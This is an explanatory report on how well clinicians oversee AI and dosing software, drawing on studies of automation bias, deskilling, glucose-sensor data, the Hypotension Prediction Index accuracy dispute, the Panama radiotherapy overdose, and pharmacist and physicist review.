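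The trial was also too small to find a modest benefit, because the researchers designed it to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. An earlier, non-randomised study in the same network, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), found 13% fewer treatment errors with the AI. Even if treatment failures also fell by 13%, the AI would prevent fewer than three failures per 1,000 patients. The trial's estimate ranged from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

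The AI did seem to improve decisions as recorded in the notes. Family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high with AI, both for the diagnosis and for the treatment plan. Some of this may reflect better notes rather than better care, because officers could copy the AI's text. More direct measures of treatment, such as correct use of antibiotics for fever, did not clearly improve, though some of those comparisons involved few patients.

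The officers' responses to red signals are the most relevant evidence on oversight. A panel of physicians reviewed 1,000 of these cases and rated the AI's output as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918, and as unsafe or inappropriate in 42. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the officers' response unjustified in 716 cases. Because only 82 outputs were not rated at least mostly safe and appropriate, at least 634 of the unjustified responses were to advice that was.

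In these clinics, officers held back far more good advice than bad. But the panel worked from records, and an officer may have had a reason that nobody wrote down, such as a patient who could not pay for a test. The sample also included only red signals, so it can't show how often the AI gave a bad plan a green light and reassured an officer who might otherwise have had doubts.

OpenAI supplied computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool but had no part in designing or analysing the trial. Two of the researchers hold stock options in the company that runs the clinics.

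### Rare errors and fading skills

Over time, approving good recommendations may make a clinician worse at catching bad ones. AHRQ warns of vigilance decrement, in which people pay less attention when a system seldom fails. If two doses in 1,000 are wrong and a nurse confirms 20 doses a shift, she will see a wrong one about once every 25 shifts, after approving hundreds of correct ones.

Skill loss affects a different requirement, that the doctor knows a better action. A doctor who has let software calculate every vancomycin dose for five years may sense that a dose is wrong but be unable to work out the right one. AHRQ also describes the generation effect, in which people remember information better if they produced it than if they only read it. A doctor who reviews a plan may therefore remember less about the patient than one who wrote it, which would make the next wrong recommendation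 harder to spot.

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy in Poland. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after they began using AI in other procedures. The share in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), as HMP Global Learning Network reports. The drop remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

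A before-and-after study can't rule out the effects of other changes over the same period. Doctors might have become busier, for example. Once the clinics had AI, the patients who had a colonoscopy without it may also have differed from earlier patients in ways that age and sex don't capture. And doctors who had grown used to the AI's help may have looked less carefully without it, which would be a change in effort and easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

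However, the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* treats Okumura and colleagues' prospective study of long-term AI use as a reassuring sign. If the loss of skill is real, hospitals would have to decide how to respond. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre notes that AI still finds more cancers overall, but thinks it could be a problem if the people overseeing it put less effort into their own decisions.

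Fading skills matter most when the software is unavailable or wrong, and hospitals rely on a clinician's approval to catch its errors. A clinician whose unaided performance has dropped by a fifth is a weaker safeguard than the hospital assumes. Finding adenomas is a visual task, so dosing skills may fade at a different rate. A hospital could check by occasionally asking clinicians to write down the dose they would choose before they see the software's recommendation.

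### What European and American rules ask of the reviewer

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

These rules do not apply yet. The act originally set a general start date of 2 August 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. An amending law has since moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products such as medical devices, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. High-risk dosing software that is part of a medical device would have until 2 August 2028 to comply.

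Knowing that a system can be wrong is a weak safeguard on its own. Most of the students Lyell and colleagues tested followed a false alert, even though they knew alerts could be wrong. The power to disregard or stop the system is a more practical requirement, because a nurse without it can't act on an error she notices.

In the United States, decision support software is exempt from medical device regulation only if it meets four criteria. The fourth is that the software must be intended to let clinicians independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on it. The FDA explained its current reading of the criteria in non-binding guidance issued on 29 January 2026, which replaced a version issued three weeks earlier.

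According to the CITI Program, to meet the fourth criterion a developer should state in plain language which patients the software is for, what data it needs, how it was developed and validated, and what its known limitations are. The display should also point out missing or unusual data. Clinicians making urgent decisions may not have time to use this information. The FDA will therefore consider how urgent the decision is and how automated the software is, according to the National Law Review.

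Much dosing software is likely to fail at least one criterion. A doctor treating a patient in shock has little time to review a program's recommended vasopressor dose. Software that analyses readings from a continuous glucose monitor (CGM), a sensor under the skin that estimates glucose every few minutes, fails the first criterion. The FDA counts repeated readings as a "pattern", not as ordinary medical information. Software that fails a criterion is not banned, but it remains subject to the FDA's rules for medical devices.

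Software that meets all four criteria for the exemption can reach patients without device review, and the clinician is expected to catch its mistakes. The fourth criterion concerns what the developer intends and discloses, but developers don't have to show that clinicians who can see the basis for a recommendation reject bad ones. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, image-based explanations gave clinicians little protection from biased predictions. Written reasons for a dose might work better than marked X-rays, but the law does not require anyone to test this.

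### What jurors think of a doctor who disagrees with the AI

Clinicians also have to consider what happens if they override the software and are wrong. In a 2026 study that Penn State describes, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues gave mock jurors a hypothetical malpractice case in which a radiologist missed an abnormality that AI had flagged, and the patient came to harm. About 75% of jurors found a breach of the duty of care when the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI's result, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it first without the AI and then again with it.

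The patient suffered the same harm in both versions, so the extra reading seems to have persuaded some jurors that the radiologist had taken proper care. This gives doctors a reason to record their own judgement before looking at the software's. Doing so might not help patients much, because participants in the Swedish ear study answered first and still often deferred to the AI. A hospital that adopted double reading could therefore reduce its legal risk without catching any more errors.

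The results also suggest when doctors might defer against their better judgement. Suppose, as a rough invented calculation, that either the doctor's dose or the software's is right, and she thinks hers has a 55% chance. If she overrides the software, she has a 45% chance of being wrong, and a juror who thinks like those in the experiment would then blame her 75% of the time. Her risk of blame is

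0.45 × 0.75 = 0.34

If she follows the software, she has a 55% chance of being wrong. If *b* is the chance that a juror would then blame her, following is safer for her, though not for the patient, when 0.55*b* is below 0.34, or *b* is below about 61%. If she had recorded her own judgement first, the 75% would fall to 53%, and *b* would have to be below about 43%. If she were 80% sure of her own dose, *b* would have to be below 19% even without that record. The pressure to defer is therefore strongest when the decision is close.

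The experiment did not measure *b*. A larger uncertainty is whether findings from mock jurors in a case about a scan apply to real courts in a case about a dose. AJMC (2026), a managed-care journal's news site, notes that the results may not predict real outcomes and that nobody knows whether double reading would protect a radiologist when the AI also misses the abnormality.

Jurors may judge a clinician's disagreement with software harshly because they overestimate the software. Bernstein told AJMC that people tend to believe AI is more accurate than it is, and jurors who knew its error rate were more likely to side with the radiologist. If so, a hospital that records how often its software is wrong would protect clinicians who override it for good reason. A log of every override with no error rate could weaken their defence, because it would give a patient's lawyer a list of the times the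 doctor disagreed with the software.

### The case for keeping the decision human

A clinician can supply facts missing from the record and can also decide with the patient what the treatment is for. A model can minimise the risk of death, but a patient may care more about going home.

People and machines also tend to make different mistakes. Analytica-world's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that a team led by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development got the most accurate results by combining human and AI diagnoses. The team attributed this to the different errors that humans and AI models make. A thousand clinicians will not all make the same mistake on the same day, as a faulty model can. Some will notice a problem that no developer anticipated, and their reports can lead to a correction.

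This argument is strong when people form their own view, but weaker when they only approve a recommendation. Suppose the clinician in the earlier example chose every dose herself before seeing the software's, and was right 85% of the time. If her errors were unrelated to the software's, she would have the right dose for 17 of the 20 patients whose recommendation was wrong, compared with the 12 she corrected as a reviewer. The true gain would be smaller, because patients who are hard for the software are often hard for doctors too. She would also disagree with about 147 of the 980 correct recommendations, and someone would have to settle each disagreement. Independent judgement catches more errors than approval does, but it takes much more of the clinician's time.

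### The case that approval only shifts blame

A clinician's signature can assign responsibility without preventing any errors. Janhonen and colleagues use the term "decision substitution" for cases where the software has in effect made the decision but the clinician still signs for it. The developer can then say the product only supports decisions, and the hospital can point to its approval policy. This leaves the clinician responsible for a fault that they are the least able of the three to find.

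In Liu and Wu's small trial, making clinicians responsible had no detectable effect on their accuracy, so the trial doesn't support justifying that responsibility as a way to make them more careful. The mock jurors were more likely to blame a radiologist who had read the scan once than one who had read it twice. A hospital that allows time for only one reading therefore increases its doctors' legal risk without giving them a choice.

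Patients are owed a person who will answer for their treatment, as defenders of approval can argue, but that person need not be whoever clicked "confirm". For example, a clinician who sets the limits within which software adjusts insulin can be accountable for those limits, and the developer for the arithmetic.

The blame argument is most convincing when the reviewer can't repeat the calculation, such as a Bayesian estimate of vancomycin clearance. A doctor who approves that dose can notice an absurd number, but a hard limit in the software would catch it more reliably. The argument is much weaker for mealtime insulin, because a nurse may know that the patient is not eating.

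A hospital could test which of these describes its own wards by adding wrong doses for fictional patients to the queue that nurses and pharmacists review. It would need to block those orders from being dispensed, then count how many the reviewers stop and how many correct doses they change. If reviewers missed most of the planted errors, the hospital would have to give them more time or better information, or stop treating their approval as a safeguard.

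## Reading data from glucose sensors, monitors and wearables

A clinician who approves a dose also relies on the measurements behind it. A laboratory glucose result is one number from one blood sample, and laboratory staff routinely check that the machine is accurate. A continuous glucose monitor (CGM) that records every five minutes produces 288 numbers a day, and nobody checks them one by one. If several consecutive readings are wrong, the dosing software and the nurse who confirms its advice may both rely on the same errors.

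### How a sensor stream differs from a blood test

The sampling rate is how often a device records a value. It can be very high during surgery, when a catheter in an artery tracks the pressure of every heartbeat. In *Comparison of differences in cohort (forwards) and case control (backwards) methodological approaches*, Davies, Sessler and colleagues (2024) analysed more than four million blood pressure readings, each averaged over 20 seconds, from 2,022 patients. A reading is usually very close to the one 20 seconds earlier, so treating each one as a separate piece of evidence would make almost any result look certain.

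CGM readings also lag behind blood glucose by several minutes, because the sensor measures glucose in the fluid between cells, where changes appear later. If blood glucose is falling by 3 mg/dL a minute and the sensor is ten minutes behind, blood glucose is already about 65 mg/dL when the display shows 95 mg/dL.

Readings also vary randomly, so manufacturers smooth them. A simple filter that averages the last three readings would turn 100, 120 and 140 into 120, which was the level five minutes ago. More smoothing gives a steadier line but a longer delay, and a clinician usually sees only the smoothed line.

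An artefact is a false reading caused by something other than the patient's physiology, such as a nurse flushing the arterial catheter. In the blood pressure data, software rejected as unreliable 1.1% of catheter readings and 2.1% of finger-cuff readings.

Some readings are missing from the data. In the insulin trial by Ying and colleagues, five of the 149 patients left early because a glucose sensor failed or was lost. Gaps in the data are seldom random. For example, a smartwatch may lose the pulse when its wearer moves vigorously, so the day's average heart rate can leave out the exercise.

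### One day of glucose readings

Time in range is the share of CGM readings between 70 and 180 mg/dL. The table shows three invented days for patients who take long-acting insulin at night and rapid-acting insulin with meals. Each reading represents five minutes.

| | Day A | Day B | Day C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Below 70** | 0 | 36 (2 am to 5 am) | 0 |
| **70 to 180** | 216 | 216 | 216 |
| **Above 180** | 72 (two hours after each meal) | 36 (7 am to 10 am) | 72 (midnight to 6 am) |
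| **Time in range** | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Each day has 216 of 288 readings in range, or 75%. On day A, the patient probably needs more insulin with meals, or needs to take it earlier. On day B, the urgent problem is the three hours of low glucose at night, which calls for less long-acting insulin. A doctor who saw only the 75% and increased every dose could cause dangerously low glucose the next night.

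Reporting time below range as well would distinguish day B from the others, but not day A from day C. Those two days have the same time in, above and below range, and only the timing suggests that the problem on day C is with the overnight insulin rather than the mealtime doses.

Averages from real data also don't show how glucose control varies over the day. In the AI group of Ying's trial, patients' glucose was in range 84.9% of the time between midnight and 8 am but 72.0% during the rest of the day.

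Suppose that on day B the sensor lost its signal from 2 am to 5 am. The report would contain 252 readings, of which 216 were in range, so time in range would rise from 75% to 86%. The low readings would be missing, and the only readings out of range would be the high ones after breakfast. Those might lead a doctor to increase the insulin of a patient who had spent three hours with low glucose.

Pressure on the sensor can mislead in the opposite direction. When a patient sleeps on the arm with the sensor, the reading can drop even though blood glucose has not changed. If this happened for 90 minutes on day A, 18 readings would fall below 70 and time in range would drop to 69%. Software that lowers the dose after any low reading would then reduce insulin for a patient who needs more.

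A sudden drop in the glucose reading that ends when the patient turns over suggests pressure on the sensor but doesn't prove it. Dismissing a real low as an artefact could be far more dangerous than cutting a dose unnecessarily, so the safest immediate response is a fingerprick test.

### How far specialists agree on the same data

Specialists often recommend different insulin adjustments even when they have a good glucose trace. In *Adjusting insulin doses in patients with type 1 diabetes who use insulin pump and continuous glucose monitoring*, Nimri, Dassau and colleagues (2018) gave 26 physicians the same sensor and pump data from 15 patients. For each setting, a physician could raise the insulin, lower it or leave it alone. Pairs of physicians chose the same direction a little under half the time, and opposite directions about one time in ten.

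If physicians had picked one of the three directions at random, any two would have agreed a third of the time and chosen opposite directions 22% of the time. They did better than chance, mainly by choosing opposite directions less often, but a patient's treatment still depended a good deal on which specialist read the data.

Nimri's group also developed an algorithm that adjusts pump settings. According to the review *Artificial Intelligence in Decision Support Systems for Type 1 Diabetes*, it agreed with physicians about as much as they agreed with one another. That standard is easy to meet when physicians disagree so often, and an algorithm could meet it while still giving worse advice than the best physicians.

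A trial that measures outcomes is better evidence. Nimri and colleagues later tested the algorithm for six months in just over 100 people aged 10 to 21 who used insulin pumps. The review *Transparency and Validity of Artificial Intelligence Applications in Pediatric Diabetes* reports that the algorithm was non-inferior to physicians at keeping glucose in range and that the algorithm group had fewer severe adverse events. It also notes that the algorithm's details are not fully public. *Utility and precision evidence of technology* describes another trial, in which 80 people who injected their insulin used a different CGM-based system for three months, with no significant difference in time in range.

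The disagreements may matter less than they seem to, since later corrections can bring different starting settings to the same target.

A sensor's trend arrow shows whether glucose is rising or falling and how fast. *A Head-to-Head Comparison of Two Algorithms for Adjusting Mealtime Insulin Doses* notes that there is no consensus on how much to change a dose in response. In its exploratory trial, patients had better glucose control when they followed a set method, especially the more detailed of the two tested. Patients may therefore benefit from following a consistent rule even while the best rule is unknown.

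### An index that predicts low blood pressure

The dispute over the Hypotension Prediction Index, used in surgery, concerns an error that even a clinician skilled at reading traces could not have detected from them. Anaesthetists monitor mean arterial pressure (MAP), roughly the average blood pressure over a heartbeat. Low MAP during surgery is associated with later kidney and heart injury, but it is unclear whether preventing low MAP prevents the injury.

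The index, made by Edwards Lifesciences, analyses the shape of the arterial pressure wave and gives a number from 0 to 100. A higher number means a greater chance that MAP will soon stay below 65 mmHg for at least a minute. An alarm sounds at 85. The developers reported in 2018 that 15 minutes before an episode the index had a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 87%, according to *Prediction and Prevention of Intraoperative Hypotension with the Hypotension Prediction Index*. The company claims in its brochure, *Acumen Hypotension Prediction Index software*, that the index predicts these episodes better than MAP does.

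### How the choice of cases inflated its accuracy

Enevoldsen and Vistisen (2022), in *Performance of the Hypotension Prediction Index May Be Overestimated*, traced a likely flaw to one paragraph of the developers' methods. The developers had built their data set as follows:

1. They found episodes in which MAP stayed below 65 for at least a minute. For each, they took the reading 5, 10 or 15 minutes earlier, whatever the pressure was then.
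2. They found 30-minute stretches in which MAP stayed above 75 throughout, at least 20 minutes away from any episode. From each, they took the reading in the middle.
3. They measured how well the index separated the first group of readings from the second.

The developers had required every reading in the second group to be above 75, so any reading below 75 must have come from the first group. A model could therefore predict hypotension whenever the current pressure was below 75 and never raise a false alarm in this data set.

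In an operating room, that rule would often be wrong. Davies and colleagues found that when MAP was 72, it fell below 65 within the next 15 minutes only 18% of the time. The developers' method could include readings from that 18% but none from the other 82%, so the rule would appear to be right every time.

The usual measure of accuracy in this dispute is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen reading from before an episode gets a higher risk score than one from the comparison group. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

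Suppose four MAP readings before hypotension are 68, 72, 76 and 80, and five comparison readings are 70, 74, 78, 82 and 86. The reading before hypotension is lower in 14 of the 20 possible pairs, so MAP has an AUC of 0.70. If a researcher removes the comparison readings below 75, the reading before hypotension is lower in 11 of the remaining 12 pairs. The AUC rises to 0.92, even though MAP is no better at predicting hypotension.

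The developers had also trained the index on readings selected this way, so Enevoldsen and Vistisen suspected that it had learned to rely almost entirely on current pressure. The original study could not show this because it compared the index with the change in MAP over a few minutes, a poor predictor, rather than with MAP itself. Of eight later validation studies, three selected readings in the same way and another three had accuracy curves with the same suspicious shape. One study that avoided the problem found an AUC of 0.768, but it included only 77 episodes.

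An anaesthetist could use the index for years without discovering this, because the number would rise as pressure fell and hypotension would often follow, as it would with a good predictor. Clinical knowledge could still raise suspicion. At one threshold on the original accuracy curve, the index seemed to catch over 60% of episodes with almost no false alarms. An editorial on the dispute, *The Promise and Challenges of Predictive Analytics*, called such accuracy unlikely when blood loss or a surgeon's movements can change the pressure unexpectedly. Explaining the apparent accuracy, however, meant working out which readings the researchers had left out.

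### The index against a plain blood pressure alarm

Mulder, Harmannij-Markusse and colleagues, in *The Hypotension Prediction Index is equally effective in predicting intraoperative hypotension*, compared the index with mean arterial pressure (MAP) in 100 surgical patients. The AUC for predicting hypotension within five minutes was 0.89 for the index and 0.88 for MAP. An alarm set at a MAP of 73 mmHg would have matched the index's alarm 97% of the time. About 32% of the index's alarms were correct, compared with 33% for an alarm set at a MAP of 72 mmHg.

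Rellum, Noteboom and colleagues (2025), in *The hypotension prediction index versus mean arterial pressure in predicting intraoperative hypotension*, compared the index's warnings with simple mean arterial pressure (MAP) alarms in 91 patients. The monitor shows a pop-up warning only after the index has been at 85 or above for 40 seconds. Of these warnings, 56% were right, compared with 20% to 32% of MAP alarms set between 70 and 75. The advantage disappeared when the researchers also required MAP to stay low for 40 seconds, because it had come from the delay, which filters out brief dips and could be used on any monitor.

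The correct pop-up warnings came an average of 2.6 minutes before hypotension. That may be enough time to give a drug, but it is much less than the 15 minutes originally claimed.

### The maker's reply

Davies and colleagues responded to these criticisms with a study. Edwards employed five of its 14 researchers and paid the publication fee. The team took every usable reading outside episodes of hypotension and looked forward from it, as a clinician has to. For predictions five minutes ahead, the index's AUC fell from 0.957 with the original method to 0.923 with the new one. The researchers concluded that the index was accurate with either method.

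In the same analysis, the AUC for MAP was 0.932. The index predicts hypotension, but by this measure no better than the MAP already shown on the monitor.

Davies and colleagues argue that the comparison with MAP is misleading because almost any measurement predicts its own near future, and they show that heart rate does too. They are right, and this explains why an AUC above 0.9 is less impressive than it sounds. But the same point applies to the index if the index mostly follows MAP, so it is not evidence that the index adds anything.

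They also point out that the index ranged from 7 to 98 when MAP was 75, so it cannot be a simple copy of MAP. Yet *AI for the hemodynamic assessment of critically ill and surgical patients* cites a study of 100 patients in which the two had a rank correlation of 0.99, meaning that ranking the readings by either one gives almost exactly the same order. Both findings can be true, since a few extreme values among millions of readings hardly affect a correlation. The extreme values show that the index sometimes depends on information other than MAP, but not that this information improves its predictions.

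Their most practical objection is that treating every patient whose MAP reaches 72 would mean treating 82% of them unnecessarily. This is a good reason not to treat automatically at 72, but a weaker reason to prefer the index, because about two-thirds of the index's standard alarms were false in the study by Mulder and colleagues. The strongest result in the index's favour is a calculation that using it instead of MAP would improve predictions by a net 7.6%, with false alarms and missed episodes counted equally. An independent team would need to repeat this calculation, because the result depends on the cut-off chosen for each measure.

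### What happened to patients

The 2025 meta-analysis *Effectiveness of the hypotension prediction index in non-cardiac surgeries* found that patients whose anaesthetists used the index spent about 16 fewer minutes with low blood pressure (95% confidence interval 7 to 26), although results varied widely between trials. *The Incidence of Perioperative Hypotension in Patients Undergoing Major Abdominal Surgery*, a pilot trial with 214 patients, found no benefit, possibly because anaesthetists often did not act on the alerts. *Artificial intelligence-based predictive hemodynamic monitoring in conjunction with goal-directed therapy*, a more recent pilot in face and jaw surgery, reported less hypotension.

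Earlier treatment can also lead to overtreatment. *The Use of the Hypotension Prediction Index Integrated in an Algorithm* reports a trial of 99 patients in which the group treated using the index had less hypotension but more hypertension, and received more of the vasopressor phenylephrine.

*Hemodynamic Management Guided by the Hypotension Prediction Index in Abdominal Surgery* (Ripollés-Melchor, Tomé-Roca and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of whether patients benefit from the index, with 917 patients in 28 hospitals. Moderate or severe kidney injury occurred in 6.1% of the index group and 7.0% of the usual-care group. The risk ratio was 0.89 (confidence interval 0.54 to 1.49), so the trial could have missed a substantial benefit or harm. Overall complications were also similar, at 31.9% and 29.7%. The researchers did not record blood pressure during surgery or how closely anaesthetists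 followed the protocol, so the index may have failed to reduce hypotension, or may have reduced it without protecting the kidneys.

Even the favourable trials can't settle the dispute over the algorithm, because they compared usual care with the index plus, typically, instructions for treating low blood pressure. The instructions, or closer attention to blood pressure, might explain the whole benefit. A fairer trial would give both groups the same instructions, with the index in one group and a 40-second MAP alarm at 72 or 73 in the other.

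### When the measurement itself is wrong

The blood pressure readings in that dispute were mostly sound, and the problem was which ones the developers chose. A pulse oximeter's reading can itself be wrong. The device clips onto a finger, shines red and infrared light through the skin, and estimates blood oxygen from how much light passes through. Skin pigment also absorbs light, and the device may not fully correct for it.

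*Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (Sjoding, Dickson and colleagues, 2020) compared oximeter readings with arterial blood samples taken at nearly the same time. When the oximeter showed a reassuring oxygen saturation of 92% to 96%, the blood sample showed less than 88% in about 12% of measurements from Black patients and 4% of those from white patients. The hospital records listed race, not skin colour, so the figures only approximate the effect of pigment.

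Collecting more data does not fix this kind of error. Averaging many readings reduces random noise, but if an oximeter reads 3 points too high for a patient, the average of 1,000 readings will also be about 3 points too high. A model that learns from such readings will tend to underestimate how ill some patients are. External validation (testing a model on patients from a place or period it was not built on) may not reveal the problem if the new hospital uses similar oximeters. Detecting the error requires comparing the device with a better measurement, separately for patients with different skin colours.

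### The skills these cases call for

Pressure on a glucose sensor can happen to any patient on any night, so someone close to the patient has to recognise it. The selection problem affected the evidence for every monitor that ran the index, so one careful analysis could expose it for everyone. The table sorts the skills by whether someone near each patient needs them or one analysis can serve everyone. It does not cover who in a hospital should be responsible for each skill.

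| Who needs it | Skill | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Every clinician** | Look at the trace as well as the summary | Days A and C have the same time in range but different problems |
| | Check how much of the day the sensor recorded | A lost night raises time in range from 75% to 86% |
| | Allow for delay when values change quickly | The display shows 95 when blood glucose is 65 |
| | Confirm a doubtful reading another way | A fingerprick test, or an arterial blood sample for oxygen |
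| **Specialist nurse or technician** | Recognise and correct a poor signal | Pressure on a glucose sensor, or a blocked arterial catheter |
| | Match readings to meals, insulin and sleep | High glucose after dinner, or all night |
| | Set alarm limits and delays | Requiring a low MAP to last 40 seconds |
| **Someone with statistical training** | Find out which cases a study left out | Comparison readings below 75 mmHg |
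| | Test a model against a simple rule on the same data | The index against MAP |
| | Account for missing and closely related readings | Four million readings from 2,022 patients |
| | Test for errors that differ between groups | Oximeter readings in patients with darker skin |

Research on AI literacy provides little evidence of how many clinicians have these skills. *AI and algorithmic literacy among health workers* (Iyamu, Wheelans and colleagues, 2026) found only 12 relevant studies, ten of them on people still in training. Most that measured literacy used self-rating questionnaires. A medical student who reports that she can evaluate AI output may still miss a three-hour gap in glucose readings.

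One of the 12 studies did include a practical task, in which trainee general practitioners in China judged whether GPT-4o's answers to exam-style clinical questions were correct. They struggled to identify the errors. But those were errors of medical fact, which medical training should help doctors spot. The flaw in the evidence for the Hypotension Prediction Index involved no false medical statement, so a doctor who did well on that task could still have missed it.

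## Physicists, pharmacists and statisticians who already check doses and models

Some specialists already check calculations before the results affect patients. Medical physicists check radiotherapy doses, clinical pharmacists check prescriptions, and statisticians run models that propose doses in early drug trials. Their experience gives some idea of what specialists could do about hospital AI's errors, and how many would still get through.

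### How planning software doubled the dose in Panama

In radiotherapy, a doctor called a radiation oncologist prescribes a dose of radiation, and planning software works out how long to leave the beam on. A medical physicist enters the details and checks the plan. In simplified form,

treatment time = prescribed dose / dose rate at the tumour

If radiotherapy software calculates half the true dose rate, it doubles the treatment time and the patient receives twice the prescribed dose. This happened at the National Oncology Institute in Panama between August 2000 and March 2001. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) investigated at the government's request and published its findings in *Investigation of an Accidental Exposure of Radiotherapy Patients in Panama* (2001).

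Staff at the institute placed shielding blocks in the beam to protect healthy tissue. A physicist traced each block's outline on a tablet connected to the computer. The software could map the dose for no more than four blocks per beam, but one oncologist wanted maps for treatments with five. At first the physicists left the smallest block out of the calculation. This made the dose a few per cent too low, an error they understood and accepted.

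In August 2000 they found a way to enter all the blocks as if they were one, by tracing one loop along the blocks' inner edges and then another along their outer edges. The software calculated roughly the right treatment time when the loops ran in opposite directions, but about twice the right time when they ran in the same direction. It gave no warning, and its diagram showed the blocks in their correct positions. The IAEA team later reproduced the error with one small block in a corner of the beam, which should hardly have affected the dose at the centre.

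The institute treated 28 patients using the new method. By the time the team arrived in May 2001, eight had died, at least five of them probably from the effects of radiation. The team expected about three-quarters of the 20 survivors to develop serious complications.

### Two signatures and no hand calculation

A second physicist signed each patient's chart after checking only that the first had copied the prescription and the computer's results correctly. Neither physicist checked whether the treatment time was correct.

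A rough hand calculation would have exposed the error. Suppose a beam must deliver 0.5 gray (Gy), the unit of radiation dose, and the dose rate at the tumour is 0.8 Gy per minute. The treatment should take about 0.6 minutes. If the software gives 1.25 minutes, something is clearly wrong, even if the hand calculation ignores the blocks and is 10% out.

The physicists knew how to check the software's treatment times by hand, because they had done so after it was installed in 1993. But the institute had no written procedure for checking the software's plans, and staff assumed its results were correct. They also treated 70 to 80 patients a day, many in the evening with only a technologist present. Nobody noticed that the affected patients' treatments took about twice as long as those of similar patients. This looks like automation bias, but the workload and the lack of a procedure may explain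 it just as well.

In November 2000, oncologists noticed that some patients had unusually prolonged diarrhoea and asked the physicists to review the patients' treatment plans. The physicists found nothing wrong in the charts because their usual checks did not cover the computer's calculations. They did not identify the problem until March 2001, when they told the oncologist on duty and the institute suspended treatment for patients with abnormal symptoms.

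Outside auditors had visited in February 2001, before anyone had noticed the error. They compared the software's calculated doses with doses measured in water, and the two agreed to within 2.1%. But the auditors tested only ordinary arrangements, including one with a single block, and nobody told them about the new method. Their tests showed that the software worked when staff entered blocks normally, but staff were by then entering them differently for these patients.

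The IAEA recommended a manual check of the calculated dose for every patient before the first treatment. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Information Notice 2001-08* (2001) reminded radiotherapy providers to make sure that planning software delivered the prescribed dose, but imposed no new requirements. A physicist's formal power to stop a treatment varies between countries and hospitals. Checking before the first session at least lets her raise a problem before any harm occurs.

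### How many errors physicists catch

Even a physicist who reviews every plan will miss some errors. In *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors*, Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026) asked five physicists at an American cancer centre to review 20 prostate cancer plans produced by an AI system. The researchers had deliberately entered wrong information for five patients. The prescribed dose was 66 Gy instead of 60 in two plans, and the margin around the target was too narrow in four, including one plan with both errors. Doctors treat this margin because organs move and no beam is perfectly aimed, so one that is too narrow can leave part of the tumour with too little radiation.

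Four of the five physicists noticed the wrong prescription in the first ten plans, and three noticed the one in the second ten. That is a detection rate of 70%, although the paper's abstract gives 80%. None flagged a correct prescription, but they did much worse on margins.

| | Wrong margins caught (out of 4) | Correct margins flagged as wrong (out of 16) |
|---|---|---|
| **First physicist** | 4 | 14 |
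| **Second physicist** | 4 | 11 |
| **Third physicist** | 4 | 6 |
| **Other two physicists** | 0 | 0 |

The three physicists who checked margins caught every error, but only 12 of their 43 warnings were right. Wrong margins are probably much rarer in practice. If one plan in 100 had a wrong margin and physicists flagged correct margins at the same rate, they would raise about 64 false alarms for every real error. Their colleagues might well start ignoring the warnings, as doctors ignore drug alerts.

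Margins are harder to check than prescriptions because a physicist has to measure a three-dimensional shape instead of comparing a number with the written instructions. Some reviewers recreated the margins in their own planning software, but the software drew them slightly differently from the AI system, so correct margins could look wrong. An independent recalculation is useful only if the reviewer knows how large a difference to expect. In Panama, a rough calculation would have been enough to reveal the error because the treatment time was wrong by a factor of two.

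The physicists did not have the form on which the wrong information had been entered. The study also included only five physicists, all at the same institution. Court and colleagues suggest setting default margins and warning users as soon as they change one. This would catch a mistake while the person who made it still knows what they meant to enter.

*Combining automatic plan integrity check (APIC) with standard plan document* cites an estimate that a physicist's chart check of an ordinary plan is only 60% effective, even when done perfectly. Two independent checks of that quality would catch 84% of errors (1 − 0.4 × 0.4). The second signature in Panama added much less than an independent check would have, because the second physicist repeated the first one's check.

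The task is also large. *Early detection of potential errors during patient treatment planning* cites an estimate of about 270 steps between a patient's first consultation and treatment, around 100 of them in planning. Software can take over some of the checking. After one clinic introduced automated checks, physicists found 67% fewer errors in the reference dose, according to *Improving treatment plan evaluation with automation*. They still found about four errors a day in total, many of them in prescriptions that staff had typed in.

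Despite these limits, review by a physicist is worth having. *Development and validation of a checklist* cites a study that found this review was the planning step most likely to detect an error before it affected treatment.

### Pharmacists on the ward round

Clinical pharmacists check more than the arithmetic of a dose. *Pharmacist participation in hospital ward teams and hospital readmission rates* describes pharmacists who first used primary care and hospital records to make sure each patient's drug list was accurate. They then reviewed the drugs against laboratory results and medical notes, and joined the ward round. A pharmacist working this way may find that a dose was calculated correctly but the patient should no longer be taking the drug.

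In the best-known result, from a 1999 intensive care study, preventable harm from drug orders fell from 10.4 to 3.5 cases per 1,000 patient-days when a pharmacist joined the rounds, according to *The roles and patterns of critical care pharmacists*. That would be about 50 fewer cases a year in a 20-bed unit that was always full. Klopotowska, Kuiper and colleagues (2010), in *On-ward participation of a hospital pharmacist in a Dutch intensive care unit*, also found fewer prescribing errors and less related harm in the Netherlands, where hospital pharmacists did not have a well-established role on intensive care wards.

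*A new approach on assessing clinical pharmacists' impact on prescribing errors* describes a surgical intensive care unit that introduced a pharmacist in two stages.

| | Drugs monitored | Prescribing errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No pharmacist review** | 11,755 | 1,660 | 14.1% |
| **Pharmacist reviewed prescriptions** | 12,135 | 622 | 5.1% |
| **Pharmacist also joined ward rounds** | 12,329 | 401 | 3.3% |

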